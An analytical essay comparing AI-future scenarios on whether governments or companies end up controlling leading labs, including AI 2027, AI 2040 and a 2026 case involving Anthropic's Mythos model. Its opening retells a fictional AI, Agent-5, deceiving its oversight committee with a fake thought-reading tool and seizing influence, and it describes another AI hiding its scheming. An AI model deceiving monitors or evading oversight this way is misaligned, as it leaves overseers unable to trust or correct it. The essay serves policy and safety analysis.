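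The Oversight Committee stays in place, but Agent-5 manipulates it. Agent-5 has read the company's internal messages and is better at office politics than any group of humans. It can predict what evidence would make the committee stop the project, and it makes sure that evidence never appears. It even builds a fake tool for reading a model's thoughts, which gives correct results in every test case and then wrongly reports that the thoughts are harmless. The committee is delighted and grants Agent-5 more autonomy. When frightened Chinese leaders offer unprecedented concessions in exchange for a pause, OpenBrain's leaders argue to the President that they shouldn't stop while they are winning, and he agrees.

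Within a few months, Agent-5 is a trusted adviser to most senior officials, many of whom talk to it for hours every day. AI 2027 says December 2027 was probably the last month in which humans could have kept control of their future. In 2028 Agent-5 still needs permission for high-level decisions, but the authorities almost always accept its recommendations. In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs arrange a peace treaty under which a jointly designed successor replaces both of them. The successor's real purpose is to serve the two AIs' interests, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

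The committee keeps its legal authority long after it has lost control. In Rosenbacke and colleagues' distinction, its members have the right to decide but no longer have reliable information, because most of what they know comes from the system they are supposed to oversee. Adding officials in October did not prevent this, because the officials and the executives came to depend on the same system for advice.

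This ending never uses the Defense Production Act. OpenBrain keeps its lead without its rivals' chips, so the August plan stays in the drawer.

### How slowing down leads to a merger

In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain keeps Agent-4 running at first because the faction that wants to go faster is still strong. It cuts Agent-4's copies off from their shared memory, so they have to send each other messages in English. It also brings in several dozen outside researchers, who question isolated copies about Agent-4's past work. The copies contradict each other, which exposes what Agent-4 was hiding, and OpenBrain shuts it down.

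Agent-4's replacement, Safer-1, reasons in English that people can read, but it speeds up AI research by a factor of only 20, down from 70 with Agent-4. DeepCent is catching up, so OpenBrain needs a way to protect its lead.

The President therefore negotiates with the other American AI companies in November 2027. He uses the Defense Production Act to effectively shut down the five leading competitors' AGI projects and have most of their computing power sold to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's computing power rises to 50%, as planned in August. American companies hold about 70% in total, but the 20% outside OpenBrain is scattered among small clusters, needed for critical applications or too hard to secure. The rivals' chief executives and many of their staff join OpenBrain under a new leadership structure that balances executives and government officials, with the President overseeing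 them.

In AI 2027 the government merges the labs to make up for the time lost to a safety decision, whereas in Aschenbrenner's forecast it merges them so that America can win safely and keep its secrets. The merger doesn't restore the lead immediately. In December OpenBrain and DeepCent have AIs of similar ability, but OpenBrain has five times the computing power, and that advantage matters more once AIs do all the research on both sides.

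The state absorbs the trailing companies' projects into the leading company, OpenBrain, which keeps its shareholders and whose executives keep their seats. By February 2028 investors value OpenBrain at $10 trillion, and it can buy car factories with a fraction of a percent of its shares. For OpenBrain this is soft nationalization at most. A trailing company fares much worse because it loses its AGI project and most of its chips in return for a place for its chief executive.

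### The committee's rules

If the new AI follows orders, somebody has to decide whose orders it follows. The Spec is vague on this but seems to put the company's leaders at the top. Some members of the enlarged group begin to fantasize about taking over the world, though none would describe it that way. An executive might think he has to act before the President makes the AIs personally loyal to the White House, while the President might reason that nobody voted for the chief executive. A few people could even train the AIs to serve them secretly, but the plotters fear betrayal by their allies or by the AIs, and the safety team can now read the models' reasoning.

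The Oversight Committee then writes the new balance into the Spec. It now has five to ten technology executives, from OpenBrain and its former competitors, and five to ten government officials, including the President. When instructions conflict, the AIs follow this order:

1. orders that the Oversight Committee has formally approved
2. orders from individual project leaders
3. orders from other people in the project

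The full committee must approve changes to the Spec, and the AIs must not help with unapproved attempts to change the goals of future AIs. All committee members, along with their staff and AI assistants, can read the logs of all interactions with the models. This is meant to stop anyone from using a superintelligent adviser to plot against the others. Consumers' conversations are exempt to protect their privacy. AI 2027 doesn't treat this as a loophole, because consumers don't yet have access to the most powerful models.

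The rules leave unclear whether sign-off from the full committee requires every member to agree or only a majority of all members. If it requires everyone, any single executive could block a change to the Spec, but a majority might still be able to give the AIs day-to-day orders. The range of seats also allows either officials or executives to hold a ten-to-five majority, so the committee could be a government project with company advisers or something closer to a company with government directors.

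The President seems to decide foreign policy. In February 2028 the AI lays out three strategies towards China: hold back, race hard, or make a deal. The President consults his advisers and the committee and chooses to race. In July Safer-4, by now a superintelligence, secretly bargains with its Chinese counterpart and reports the whole discussion to the White House. The two countries then agree to replace their chips with new ones that run only a jointly designed AI. That AI will put enforcing their treaty ahead of any later orders, including the committee's formal ones, so the Americans have given up part of their command in exchange for peace.

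### The 2028 election

Safer-3, the model of early 2028, could be the best campaign adviser in the world. Committee members support different candidates, but none of them can consult it secretly because the logs are shared. Some argue that the sitting government should be able to ask it which policies people want. Others reply that the same argument applies to the government's opponents. The committee gives both major parties equal access, partly out of idealism and partly because somebody would probably blow the whistle if it didn't.

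The Vice President campaigns on having stopped OpenBrain from creating dangerous superintelligence. In April, OpenBrain creates a superintelligence called Safer-4 under a committee that includes the President.

In May the public gets a smaller version of Safer-4 with undisclosed instructions to improve public feeling about AI. These instructions are hard to reconcile with the committee's even-handedness, because AI is the main issue of the campaign and a party that has promoted AI throughout its term gains if voters come to like AI.

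By September the Vice President has gone from trailing badly to leading by five points, helped by the treaty with China. When voters ask him who controls the AIs, he mentions a group of national security experts and technocrats without giving details. His opponent wants Congress in charge, but he says it would be much too slow. He wins easily. The story doesn't explain what happens to the outgoing President's seat on the committee.

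### Does the committee give up its power?

In an appendix, Kokotajlo and his co-authors argue that this arrangement can't last. The committee has the hard power but mostly leaves democratic politics alone, and people will eventually realize this and demand the power back. The committee must then surrender it or use the AIs to subvert democracy, and AI 2027 treats both outcomes as plausible.

The committee might give up power because some members want it to be widely shared. They could warn Congress about a plot, and if the committee were split, the AIs wouldn't serve only one side, so Congress would have real influence. Control might pass first to Congress and eventually to the public. But some members may be ambitious and unscrupulous, and others may fear that a more open government would uncover what they did to gain power. The AI could also offer them an unusually easy route to power,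 without violence and perhaps with elections that still look normal.

The authors think the members would probably have fought this out in 2028, and that by 2030 each would know whether their hold on power was secure, even if outsiders couldn't tell. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes the scenario's two outcomes as human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power. The second is too definite, because the appendix leaves a way back to democracy, though it depends on the choices of ten to twenty people, of whom the public can remove only the President.

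### Would the rival chief executives agree?

The merger is legally and politically possible only because the rivals cooperate. According to a footnote, they don't sue, and they accept nominal payments for their computing power when they could have held out for enormous sums. How far the Defense Production Act would reach without their consent is a separate legal question.

Their motives make some sense. They have already failed to slow OpenBrain through regulation, they trust its safety record less than OpenBrain does, and a seat on the committee may be worth more than a company that is about to become irrelevant. But all five have to agree within about a month, and once four have signed, the fifth can ask for far more than a token payment. Chief executives also answer to boards and shareholders, who get no seats and might well sue over the price. Cheng and Katzke's point about size applies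 here too, since a company like Google uses its chips for much more than training new models.

In *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* (2025), the writer SE Gyges objects that the plot suits one company suspiciously well. SE Gyges takes OpenBrain to be OpenAI, where Kokotajlo used to work, and reads the scenario as a variation on OpenAI's business plan, in which the government liquidates the competition and lets the winner absorb the staff and hardware. S.K., a reader, replies that the story would work with a different company in the lead, and that the projects could merge on more equal terms. S.K. also points out that Kokotajlo left OpenAI over safety concerns. SE Gyges's objection draws attention to how much the rivals give up in the merger, but it doesn't show that the merger is unlikely.

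Chief executives would have much less reason to agree to a sale in a closer race, where they had a fair chance of winning. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control*, the follow-up from early 2026, gives OpenBrain two strong competitors that are only one month behind, because several real companies were competing for the lead by then.

SE Gyges also finds it strange that Agent-4 does so little to protect itself. Agent-4 runs OpenBrain's cybersecurity and much of the company's daily work, so it might bribe important people or arrange a change of leadership before the committee votes. S.K. replies that Agent-4 is busy making its successor loyal to it. AI 2027 concedes in a footnote that Agent-4's scheming could very plausibly have gone unnoticed, and the follow-up scenario drops the easy shutdown.

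### Why would the President share power?

The President controls the contract, commands the armed forces and can invoke the Defense Production Act, so it is not obvious why he would accept just one of the ten to twenty seats on the committee.

The obstacles to a secret takeover don't rule out an open one. The president could argue that as commander-in-chief he should be able to give the AIs orders directly, a route that Kokotajlo and his co-authors describe. The merger probably better explains his restraint, since he needs five chief executives to cooperate quickly and they want seats on the committee in return.

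That reason weakens once the chips have changed hands, because the rivals can't easily take them back. After that, the executives' best protection is the Spec. If the AIs rank the committee above any one leader and refuse to help with unapproved changes, the President can't simply order them to obey him. But the Spec protects the executives only if the training succeeded and somebody can check that it did. Safer-3 is already hard for people to read, and AIs write most of the safety case for Safer-4, so by April 2028 the committee is relying on the AIs to uphold the agreement among its members.

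The President may also share less control than the rules suggest. Several of his allies sit on the committee, and if he can dismiss the officials, he may control half the votes or more. However, enough members vote for a fair election even though few of them support the opposition candidate. The scenario therefore depends on at least some officials acting independently of the President, who presumably appointed them.

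### Neither ending is a recommendation

Kokotajlo and his co-authors say the scenario is a forecast and that they don't endorse many of the choices in either ending, though they think slowing down was better than racing. They say the slowdown ending makes optimistic technical assumptions, and describe it as muddling through with luck, hard work on alignment and "virtuous people winning power struggles".

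SE Gyges replies that people widely took it as a recommendation anyway, and as a warning about China more than about safety. The evidence is an interview with Vice President JD Vance, who had read the scenario. When asked whether the government could pause if AI were getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. Another commenter saw it as a success that a vice president would even consider a pause.

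The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit where Kokotajlo and several co-authors work, published its recommendations in *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026 and followed with tentative proposals for US regulation in August. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by AI 2027 co-author Scott Alexander, describes the plan as a wish list rather than another prediction. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan would delay superintelligence until 2040, require more openness from the labs and spread power across more companies and countries. AI 2027's slowdown ending, by contrast, puts half the world's AI computing power under one committee.

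## What happens in scenarios where companies keep control?

In AI 2027, officials end up sharing command of the leading lab without buying or seizing it. Companies stay in charge for longer in three other well-known accounts. In Max Tegmark's story of the Omega Team, governments don't know that the AI exists. In "Big AI", from the Centre for Future Generations, a few American firms have the US government's support, and Europe depends on their products. AI 2040: Plan A leaves the labs private but puts them under strict rules.

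### The Omega Team

Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher at MIT, opens his book *Life 3.0* (2017) with a short story, reprinted in Nautilus as *The Last Invention of Man*. In the story, the Omega Team is a small group inside a company that sells ordinary AI products. Their colleagues see them as dreamers who are decades from building general AI, and the team encourages this. Their chief executive warns them that if powerful governments found out how close the team was, those governments would do almost anything to shut it down or steal its code, including kidnapping people. Tegmark therefore expects governments to react at least as strongly as Aschenbrenner expects them to. The company in his story keeps control only because governments never find out about the team's progress.

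The team starts its AI, Prometheus, at nine on a Friday morning, after telling their families that they are on a corporate retreat. Prometheus is slightly worse than its makers at programming AI systems but works far faster. It finishes its first redesign of itself by ten, and by two in the afternoon its fifth version has far outperformed the team's benchmarks. That night Prometheus starts earning money on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people small sums for tasks such as transcribing recordings, through thousands of accounts that the team has set up under false names. The team doubles its money every eight hours until it makes about $1 million a day, and stops there because earning more would attract attention. The team no longer has to ask the company's chief financial officer for cash, so most of the company knows no more about the project than the government does.

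The Omegas want to sell computer games next, but their cybersecurity specialist talks them out of it. A game needs full access to the player's computer, which might let Prometheus escape onto the internet, and a curious player might study the code. They choose animated films instead, which carry no such risk and raise no questions about who the actors are. Their new media company has no public link to them and claims to buy its shows from small studios in places like Yakutsk, where few journalists will investigate. Within three months it earns over $100 million a day. When people start to suspect that strong AI is involved, spokespeople in Manhattan repeat the cover story, and the company hires human screenwriters who don't know about Prometheus.

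With this money the team builds data centers through shell companies, and the staff believe they are running an ordinary cloud business. Prometheus writes research reports for engineers in several countries, who believe the reports come from colleagues at other sites. Within two years the engineers are making the best computer hardware in the world, which the team keeps for Prometheus. Other inventions reach the market through startups that seem unrelated, while lawyers hide their common owner.

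By then the Omegas also have political protection. Their companies hire laid-off workers for community projects and donate generously to local politicians. Their free news channels first try to win people's trust. About two years after the launch of Prometheus, the channels start trying to change political opinions. In countries with censorship, they do what the government asks at first, and Prometheus advises the team on whom to flatter and bribe. Voters come to support lower taxes, smaller armies, fewer government services, free trade and open borders, all of which weaken states. Voters also want more democracy, which helps the Omegas because the Omegas have the best means of influencing elections. Prometheus picks the candidates. Eventually the Humanitarian Alliance, a charity that the companies fund, has a larger budget than all governments combined and does most of their work. Impett's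 *Prometheus Wired* describes the result as a world state run by the computer's company.

Tegmark makes a fairly good case for the later part of this story. The old industries all want bailouts, so they have to compete for limited public money. The political left and right each like part of the new program. The poorest half of humanity had earned only about 4% of the world's income, so the companies can make billions of voters better off with a modest share of their profits. A government that discovered the truth at this stage would have to act against its own voters.

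Tegmark mostly assumes the earlier part of the story. Prometheus has to become superhuman at its main task in an afternoon, on one company's computers, because a slower project would need money and chips that somebody would ask about. Even with that fast start, the team has to keep its secret for the several years that the takeover lasts. During those years nobody on the team defects or boasts, the lawyers who know who owns what stay quiet, and no foreign spy gets into a company known for its AI research. In AI 2027, OpenBrain briefs the White House partly because officials might find out anyway, and Chinese spies steal its model soon afterwards. That seems more likely for a leading lab that everyone is already watching.

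### Big AI and "Silicon blackmail"

The companies in the second scenario, Big AI, are famous, and governments know roughly what they can do. The scenario comes from *The future of AI* (2025), a study by the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, which sets out five scenarios with two endings each. The scenarios differ mainly in whether automated research makes AI progress fast or progress levels off, and in whether a single dominant actor or several competitors develop advanced AI. The dominant actor could be either a company or a government, so the state's absence from Big AI comes from the scenario's more detailed assumptions.

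In Big AI, agents become good enough to transform office work but still need people to supervise them. They speed up AI research by about 50%, far less than in an intelligence explosion. Training costs billions of dollars, which keeps newcomers out, and American firms get the best chips because the United States controls the supply. Big AI also assumes that the agents matter a great deal to the economy but aren't militarily decisive, which removes Aschenbrenner's main reason for a government project.

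Washington intervenes in the companies' favor. In 2026, people use open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, to make deepfakes of the President and key allies. Executives from the big labs, including OmniAI, privately tell him that releasing such models is dangerous. OmniAI is the leading open-weight developer, but investors have just pushed it to keep its best models closed. Critics accuse the labs of using regulation to get rid of competitors. In the ending called "Silicon blackmail", the President signs an order in early 2027 that stops cloud providers from hosting training runs for open-weight models above 10^26 operations. President Biden's order had used the same threshold to decide which developers had to report to the government. The new order protects the five largest firms, known as the Big Five, from cheaper rivals. It is also written to apply abroad, under threat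 of tighter limits on chip exports.

The European Commission responds by enforcing its technology laws more strictly, with surprise audits and larger fines. Two of the Big Five suspend their European operations, and rumors spread that the firms have quietly divided up the world market. By 2028 office workers depend on the Big Five's tools because they have no alternative, and the three firms still in Europe lobby for weaker rules and hint that they might leave too. The Commission refuses to weaken the rules. Within weeks American firms begin pausing their services across the EU, and European governments struggle to keep essential digital systems running.

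In the other ending, "The agent economy", the United States also restricts open models, but a European company, NimbusAI, trains a competitive model on a new European computing cluster. One American firm carries out its threat to leave, and the other four stay. The threat fails because Europeans have an alternative. By contrasting the two endings, the Centre for Future Generations argues that dependence on a company's products limits what a government can do to it.

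The argument covers only foreign governments, however. The EU could never have nationalized a Californian company, and the worst it could do was fine the firms or shut them out. The US government controls the chips, has the companies within its borders and has just shown that it can tell cloud providers what to host, but it never gets into a serious dispute with the Big Five. The scenario explores what would happen if a few firms controlled AI too completely for governments to challenge them, but the only government that challenges them is a foreign one. The scenario assumes American restraint, which political favor explains better than dependence on the firms does. Dependence might even make the US government less restrained, since a government that can't function without five suppliers has a strong reason to make sure it can give them orders.

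The same study suggests that Washington might step in if AI were more dangerous and the public were alarmed. In its "Diplomacy" scenario, AI speeds up its own improvement and developers find it increasingly hard to control. Safety tests on an American model reveal hidden dangers in 2026, which leads to a pause in development, and a second incident in 2027 increases public pressure. The United States and Britain take the lead in setting safety norms, and governments start joint research with the companies and plan a global monitoring agency.

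Even when governments regulate the companies in these scenarios, they don't take them over. In "Licensed utopia", one ending of Diplomacy, a global licensing system makes AI safe and widely useful but lets a few licensed firms corner the market. Their protected position is much like the one they have in Big AI, although the state can now take their licenses away.

### Who owns the labs in AI 2040?

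The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a plan for the US government. Thomas Larsen led the project, and Kokotajlo is one of his five co-authors. The team expects superintelligence in about 2030 without the plan, ten years earlier than with it.

Hamamoto (2026) summarizes the plot year by year in *What Is AI 2040?*. Congress passes a transparency law in 2027 that changes little, and AI is the biggest issue in the 2028 election. In 2029 the new president proposes a joint slowdown to China, which agrees. Owners of large data centers declare their chips, and each country sends inspectors to the other. Training stops for a time, while devices in the data centers confirm that the chips are running only existing models. The Omegas' secret data centers would probably fail such an inspection.

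Training resumes in 2030, with almost all research published so that outsiders can check it. This lets dozens of companies in many countries catch up with the leaders. In 2035, when AI matches top human experts in every field, the governments pause again to work on making it trustworthy.

The labs stay private throughout. According to Astral Codex Ten, existing companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek still train the models and sell them to businesses. They must do this in monitored data centers and stay below a capability limit, which both countries raise at the same time. Kokotajlo explains in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that each country regulates its own companies and everyone can check what the others are doing. There is no world regulator. Governments collect most of the money from permits for computing power and robots and pay it out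 to citizens, starting at $45,000 per American adult in 2032.

Plan A is a very strict form of regulation, but company leaders still run the labs and choose what to build below the capability limit that governments set. The regulator could stop a chief executive from training a model above that limit, and in effect so could China, but the regulator couldn't make a company build a product that its chief executive didn't want to build.

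The domestic rules the team proposed in August 2026 would interfere more with company management. One option would require labs to use perhaps 70% of their computing power to serve customers and 25% for transparent safety work, leaving 5% for everything else, including building better models.

### The other plans

The scenario also includes short sketches of what happens if the president chooses differently at the decision point in 2029. One of the authors said in the discussion of AI Futures Project's announcement that the sketches' endings are deliberately ambiguous. Hamamoto gives the range of probabilities that five of the authors assign to each plan.

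| Plan | What the United States does | Who runs the leading labs | Authors' odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Agrees on a verified slowdown with China | Private companies under national regulators | 3–15% |
| B | Sabotages China's AI projects to gain time for safety work | One merged project under the President | 8–15% |
| C+ | Gains time through domestic regulation | Private companies under US rules | 8–25% |
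| C | Lets the leading lab spend some of its lead on safety | Private companies, then as in AI 2027's slowdown ending | 10–20% |
| D | Races at almost full speed | Private companies, then as in AI 2027's race ending | 25–50% |
| S | Seeks a worldwide halt to frontier development | Nobody trains better models, but existing ones keep running | Not given separately |

In Plan B, the President ultimately controls a single project with the staff, chips and algorithms of the major American labs. This is close to Aschenbrenner's Project, and the authors think even a well-run version would be much worse than Plan A, mainly because it could lead to war. Plans C and D begin with private labs, but for what happens next the authors refer readers to the two endings of AI 2027, and in both, officials sit on the leading company's Oversight Committee. The government therefore gains at least some control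 in three of the plans, including D, which all five authors consider the most likely.

The odds are for the plans as a whole, so they don't measure how likely a merger is. Somebody could sabotage Chinese data centers without merging the American labs, or merge the labs during a race.

### The missing takeover

A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement objects that the government never simply takes over the AI companies in Plan A, despite strong political motives to do so. By 2028 voters dislike the companies, Congress is worried, and both presidential candidates keep proposing more dramatic measures. The simplest promise tends to win such a contest, and few are simpler than taking over the companies. The reader points out that the United States once banned alcohol, which was at least as drastic. The reader also argues that a government that believes superintelligence is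 coming and is dangerous would be unlikely to leave it in private hands, while a government that doesn't believe this has no reason to make a deal with China.

The objection overlooks Plan B, but it is fair to Plan A. The second half of the dilemma seems right, since nobody would accept foreign inspectors in American data centers over a technology they considered ordinary. The first half is weaker because Plan A doesn't allow companies to build superintelligence before 2040. Until then, their AI is more like a civilian nuclear reactor than a bomb, and governments let private companies run reactors. Still, by 2035 the companies have vast numbers of AIs as good as the best human weapons designers, and a president might well want to command them directly.

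Séb Krier, who works at an AI lab, has the opposite worry. He called Plan A "de facto" nationalization and warned that it would give the state tools for repression. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* answers that the companies stay private and that the government would find it harder to bully them than it does today. At present the executive branch can block a model with export controls, and the public can't tell whether that model was more dangerous than its competitors. If all research is public, outsiders can check. The response adds that the President can already use the Defense Production Act against a company whenever he likes. A commenter replies that using such powers uses up a lot of a president's political capital and that he may lose in court, whereas Plan A would make much of this control routine.

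The commenter has a point, and a team member conceded in the same discussion that Plan A involves governments in AI more than they are now. But Krier's label is too strong for a system where companies choose their own products and compete for customers. The team's reply also explains why it wants to avoid a government takeover. Kokotajlo thinks it would be terrible if a few chief executives, or one president, commanded armies of AI geniuses, so nationalizing the labs would cause one of the problems the plan is meant to solve.

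Plan A argues that a takeover would be unnecessary because, under the plan, the government can already stop dangerous training, see how models work and collect much of the profit. The government would gain little more from owning the labs except the ability to use the AI for its own purposes, which is what an ambitious president would want most. The argument therefore gives a president a good reason not to take over the labs, but it doesn't show that a president would refrain. Astral Codex Ten explains that in Plan A America makes only good choices, while every other country has to behave believably. As a result, Plan A gives much more detail on why China would agree to the deal than on why the White House would leave the companies alone.

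Ownership has received little attention in the wider debate. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi Mowshowitz lists the five points he expects people to remember, all about slowing down, China, chips or the speed of change.

### Could the rules hold?

Private ownership under Plan A depends on regulators who can keep up with the companies. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement imagines an Indian company publishing a vague paper about a new training method. The American regulator has only 200 employees, a quarter of whom joined because they worry that an ocean data center is harming fish. By the time it has talked to its Indian counterpart, Europeans and two American companies have probably copied the method. A month later, tests suggest that the new models may be more inclined to scheme against their developers, but by then everyone is using the method and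 the President is busy with a war in the Middle East. The reader expects the companies that bend the rules most to do best.

If that is right, the companies would keep more control than the plan intends. The authors can reply that labs have less reason to invent new methods when research is published, since competitors will see them too. But according to another participant, co-author Romeo Dean has conceded that slowing such research would fall mostly to regulators.

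The American and Chinese governments also have to cooperate. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes the plan for having no clear procedure for handling disputes before one side destroys the other's data centers. The plan deliberately makes this destruction possible by putting China's new data centers in Canada and America's in Mongolia, so that neither country can race ahead if the deal collapses. The companies would have no say in whether the data centers are destroyed, though these are their most valuable property. After a collapse, the president would face the 2029 choice again, with a hostile China and a much stronger case for merging the labs.

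## What sends a scenario down one branch or the other?

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom argues that a government would probably try to nationalize any project on its territory that it believed to be close to an intelligence explosion, but would do nothing if it didn't see the explosion coming. At the time, intelligence agencies did not seem to be looking very hard for such projects, presumably because almost everybody thought superintelligence was a long way off. He expected them to start watching once prestigious scientists said it might be near, and the state could then promptly take over any project that made enough progress.

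Bostrom gives several reasons why a state might still miss its chance. Some breakthroughs come with little warning. A secret project could pass as ordinary software development, and working out what its code was for would take so many skilled people that agencies could check only a few suspected projects. The subject might become taboo among officials, or so associated with hype that respected scientists avoided it. Even an agency that got everything right might fail to persuade its political leaders. Roosevelt and Truman both still had doubts about the atomic bomb after the Manhattan Project had reached full size.

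Some of this is out of date. Bostrom thought AI research needed only a personal computer, which would make it hard to monitor, but the leading labs now depend on data centers that cost billions of dollars. Carrigan (2023), in *Nick Bostrom’s curiously exaggerated expectations of government regulation of AI*, calls the argument politically naive for assuming that technology firms aren't already tied to the national security state. Large data centers and government ties make it harder to hide a whole project the way Tegmark's Omega Team does, but they reveal much less about a model that nobody outside the lab has tried. Officials can know where a lab is, how much electricity it uses and how to reach its chief executive, and still not learn what its newest system can do until months later.

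### Seven triggers

In the scenarios and the American debate of 2026, seven kinds of event give a government a reason to take control of the leading lab. Any of them can happen without leading to a takeover if officials don't know what is happening, the President favors the company, employees threaten to leave, or the government is satisfied with being a customer.

| Trigger | Where it appears | What can block it |
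|---|---|---|
| A frightening capability | Situational Awareness; AI 2027; the Mythos episode of 2026 | Satisfaction with being a customer, since officials can buy the capability they fear |
| Discovered espionage | Situational Awareness; AI 2027 | Official ignorance until somebody detects the theft, then satisfaction with stricter security terms |
| A rival state close behind | Situational Awareness; AI 2027's slowdown ending; Plan B in AI 2040 | Presidential favor, if the President thinks the company will win sooner when left alone |
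| A leak and public anger | AI 2027 | Employee resistance, which saves OpenBrain's chief executive |
| Fear of the company's own power | AI 2027; the Omega Team's chief executive expects it | Official ignorance or presidential favor |
| A refusal of a military demand | The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 | Satisfaction with being the customer of a more willing lab |
| Financial failure | Public proposals of 2026 | Presidential favor for a private buyer, or satisfaction with buying from the labs that survive |

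A rival state close behind is the trigger whose effect is hardest to predict, because it can lead to either government takeover or continued company control. Aschenbrenner expects it to produce The Project, a government-run effort to build AGI, but in AI 2027 it also gives the President a reason not to disrupt the company he needs to win the race.

The obstacles also differ in how long they last. A briefing or a leaked memo can end officials' ignorance. Presidential favor can end with a quarrel or an election. Employee resistance weakens as AI takes over their work. The government's satisfaction with being a customer probably lasts longest, because a government that gets what it wants from a supplier has little reason to run the supplier. But that satisfaction would end quickly if officials began to fear the company or its AI.

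The same trigger can therefore have very different results at different times. Officials in AI 2027 answer their first alarming briefing with a few security requirements, and by the end of the race branch they depend on advice from the system they would have to seize. A takeover has to come after officials start to take superintelligence seriously and before the lab's AI can outmaneuver them. Faster research shortens that period.

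### What a three-month delay costs

Leo Szilard got Albert Einstein to sign a letter to Roosevelt, dated August 1939, about the possibility of an atomic bomb. The full effort to build one began over two years later, around the turn of 1942. The United States could safely wait that long because nobody else was close to having a bomb.

In AI 2027, by September 2027 OpenBrain's AI is making algorithmic progress about fifty times as fast as human researchers would. Algorithmic progress means better methods for training and running AI, as opposed to more or faster chips. Suppose that officials take three months, a quarter of a year, to decide what to do about the lab:

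0.25 years × 50 = 12.5 years of ordinary algorithmic progress

At fiftyfold speed, three months would equal 12.5 years, the time between mid-2014, shortly before Bostrom's book came out, and December 2026. If officials ordered a study of the lab's best model in September, the model it described would be that out of date by December, at least in its methods. At the twentyfold speed of the slowdown ending, three months would equal five years. The two-year delay from 1939 to 1941 would equal a century at fiftyfold speed.

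The arithmetic may make the government's position look worse than it is. It counts only algorithms, and better software at a lab doesn't mean chip factories and power stations get built fifty times faster. It also assumes that officials start from nothing, whereas in AI 2027 they get an early briefing and have contingency plans by August. Officials with a plan ready don't have to study the subject from scratch, so they might make a decision in days.

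They could also use AI themselves, to read test results or draft orders. That would speed up the analysis much more than the meetings, votes and court hearings, where people have to persuade each other. A publicly available model might be far weaker than the system they want to judge. The lab's best model would give them better analysis, but if it were misaligned it could mislead them, as Agent-5 does in the race ending.

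Above all, the calculation treats every government response as equally slow. An order to stop can take effect the same day, but taking command of the lab takes much longer because officials need people who can decide what it should do next. The US government's dealings with Anthropic in 2026 included both a very fast order and a lot of slow work.

### How the government responded to Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in early April 2026 but withheld it from wide release because it was so good at hacking. It gave selected companies and institutions access through Project Glasswing, a program to find and fix software flaws before attackers could use them. This is close to one of the shocks Aschenbrenner described and came roughly when he expected.

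Officials knew about the model's risks, so ignorance was not an obstacle. According to RTÉ, Anthropic was already discussing the model's offensive and defensive uses with the government. Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026) reported that in the week of the launch, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of the big banks to the Treasury to make sure they were protecting their systems. One senior official later called the model a "red flashing light". Raw Story's *Panicked White House scrambles as 'red flashing light' warns of insidious risk* (2026), which summarizes a Wall Street Journal investigation, describes days of urgent, round-the-clock calls.

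The administration then sought wider access to Mythos, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on April 17, even though the government was fighting his company in court.

The government was slow even to get access to Anthropic's Mythos model. ChinaTechNews' *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026) reports that the Federal Reserve had no access to Mythos for at least three months after it had warned the banks. In *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption*, Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) report that technology chiefs at federal agencies told them they had no clear direction on how to get the model or use it. Whatever the reasons, a government that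 can't give its central bank access to a model within three months would struggle to run the lab that made it.

Finley (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* that in joint tests by intelligence agencies and Anthropic, the model found flaws in highly secure government systems within hours. Senator Mark Warner said that it "broke into almost all of our classified systems", but an unnamed official cautioned that finding a flaw within hours doesn't mean the model could exploit it as quickly.

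Presidential favor mattered most in May, though it extended to the whole industry. President Trump was due to sign an order on May 21 that would have put new models through an extended government review. David Sacks, his former AI czar, talked him out of it at the last minute, which angered Wiles and Bessent, according to Raw Story. Trump told reporters that he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China, PBS reported. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the order he signed on June 2 asks developers to give the government 30 days with a new model before release. Companies can decline, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the order expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing.

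About eight weeks passed between the launch of Mythos and a voluntary arrangement. At the fiftyfold speed in AI 2027, more than seven years of ordinary algorithmic progress would have happened in that time.

On June 12, ten days after the order, the government took a much more forceful step and used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic cut off every customer that day to be sure of complying. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) argues that the reported way around Fable's safeguards had exposed only a few minor, previously known flaws that other public models could also find, and that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent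 process set out in statute.

More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives also asked the government to withdraw the directive, according to Associated Press (2026). They wrote that the Mythos models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good at these tasks", and that America's defenders needed them.

The government relented in stages. Trump said in June that Anthropic had "behaved very responsibly", according to PYMNTS's *White House Says Anthropic No Longer Security Threat* (2026). On June 26 the Commerce Department let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls on June 30, after Anthropic agreed to new safeguards, CyberScoop reported. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, as quoted by Fortune (2026).

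For eighteen days, the government overrode Anthropic's decision about who could use its best models, and Anthropic changed its product to get them back on sale. The government exercised an effective veto over release, which is much less than command of the lab, since the dispute was never about what Anthropic should train next. The voluntary order of June 2 had also been a poor guide to what alarmed officials would do.

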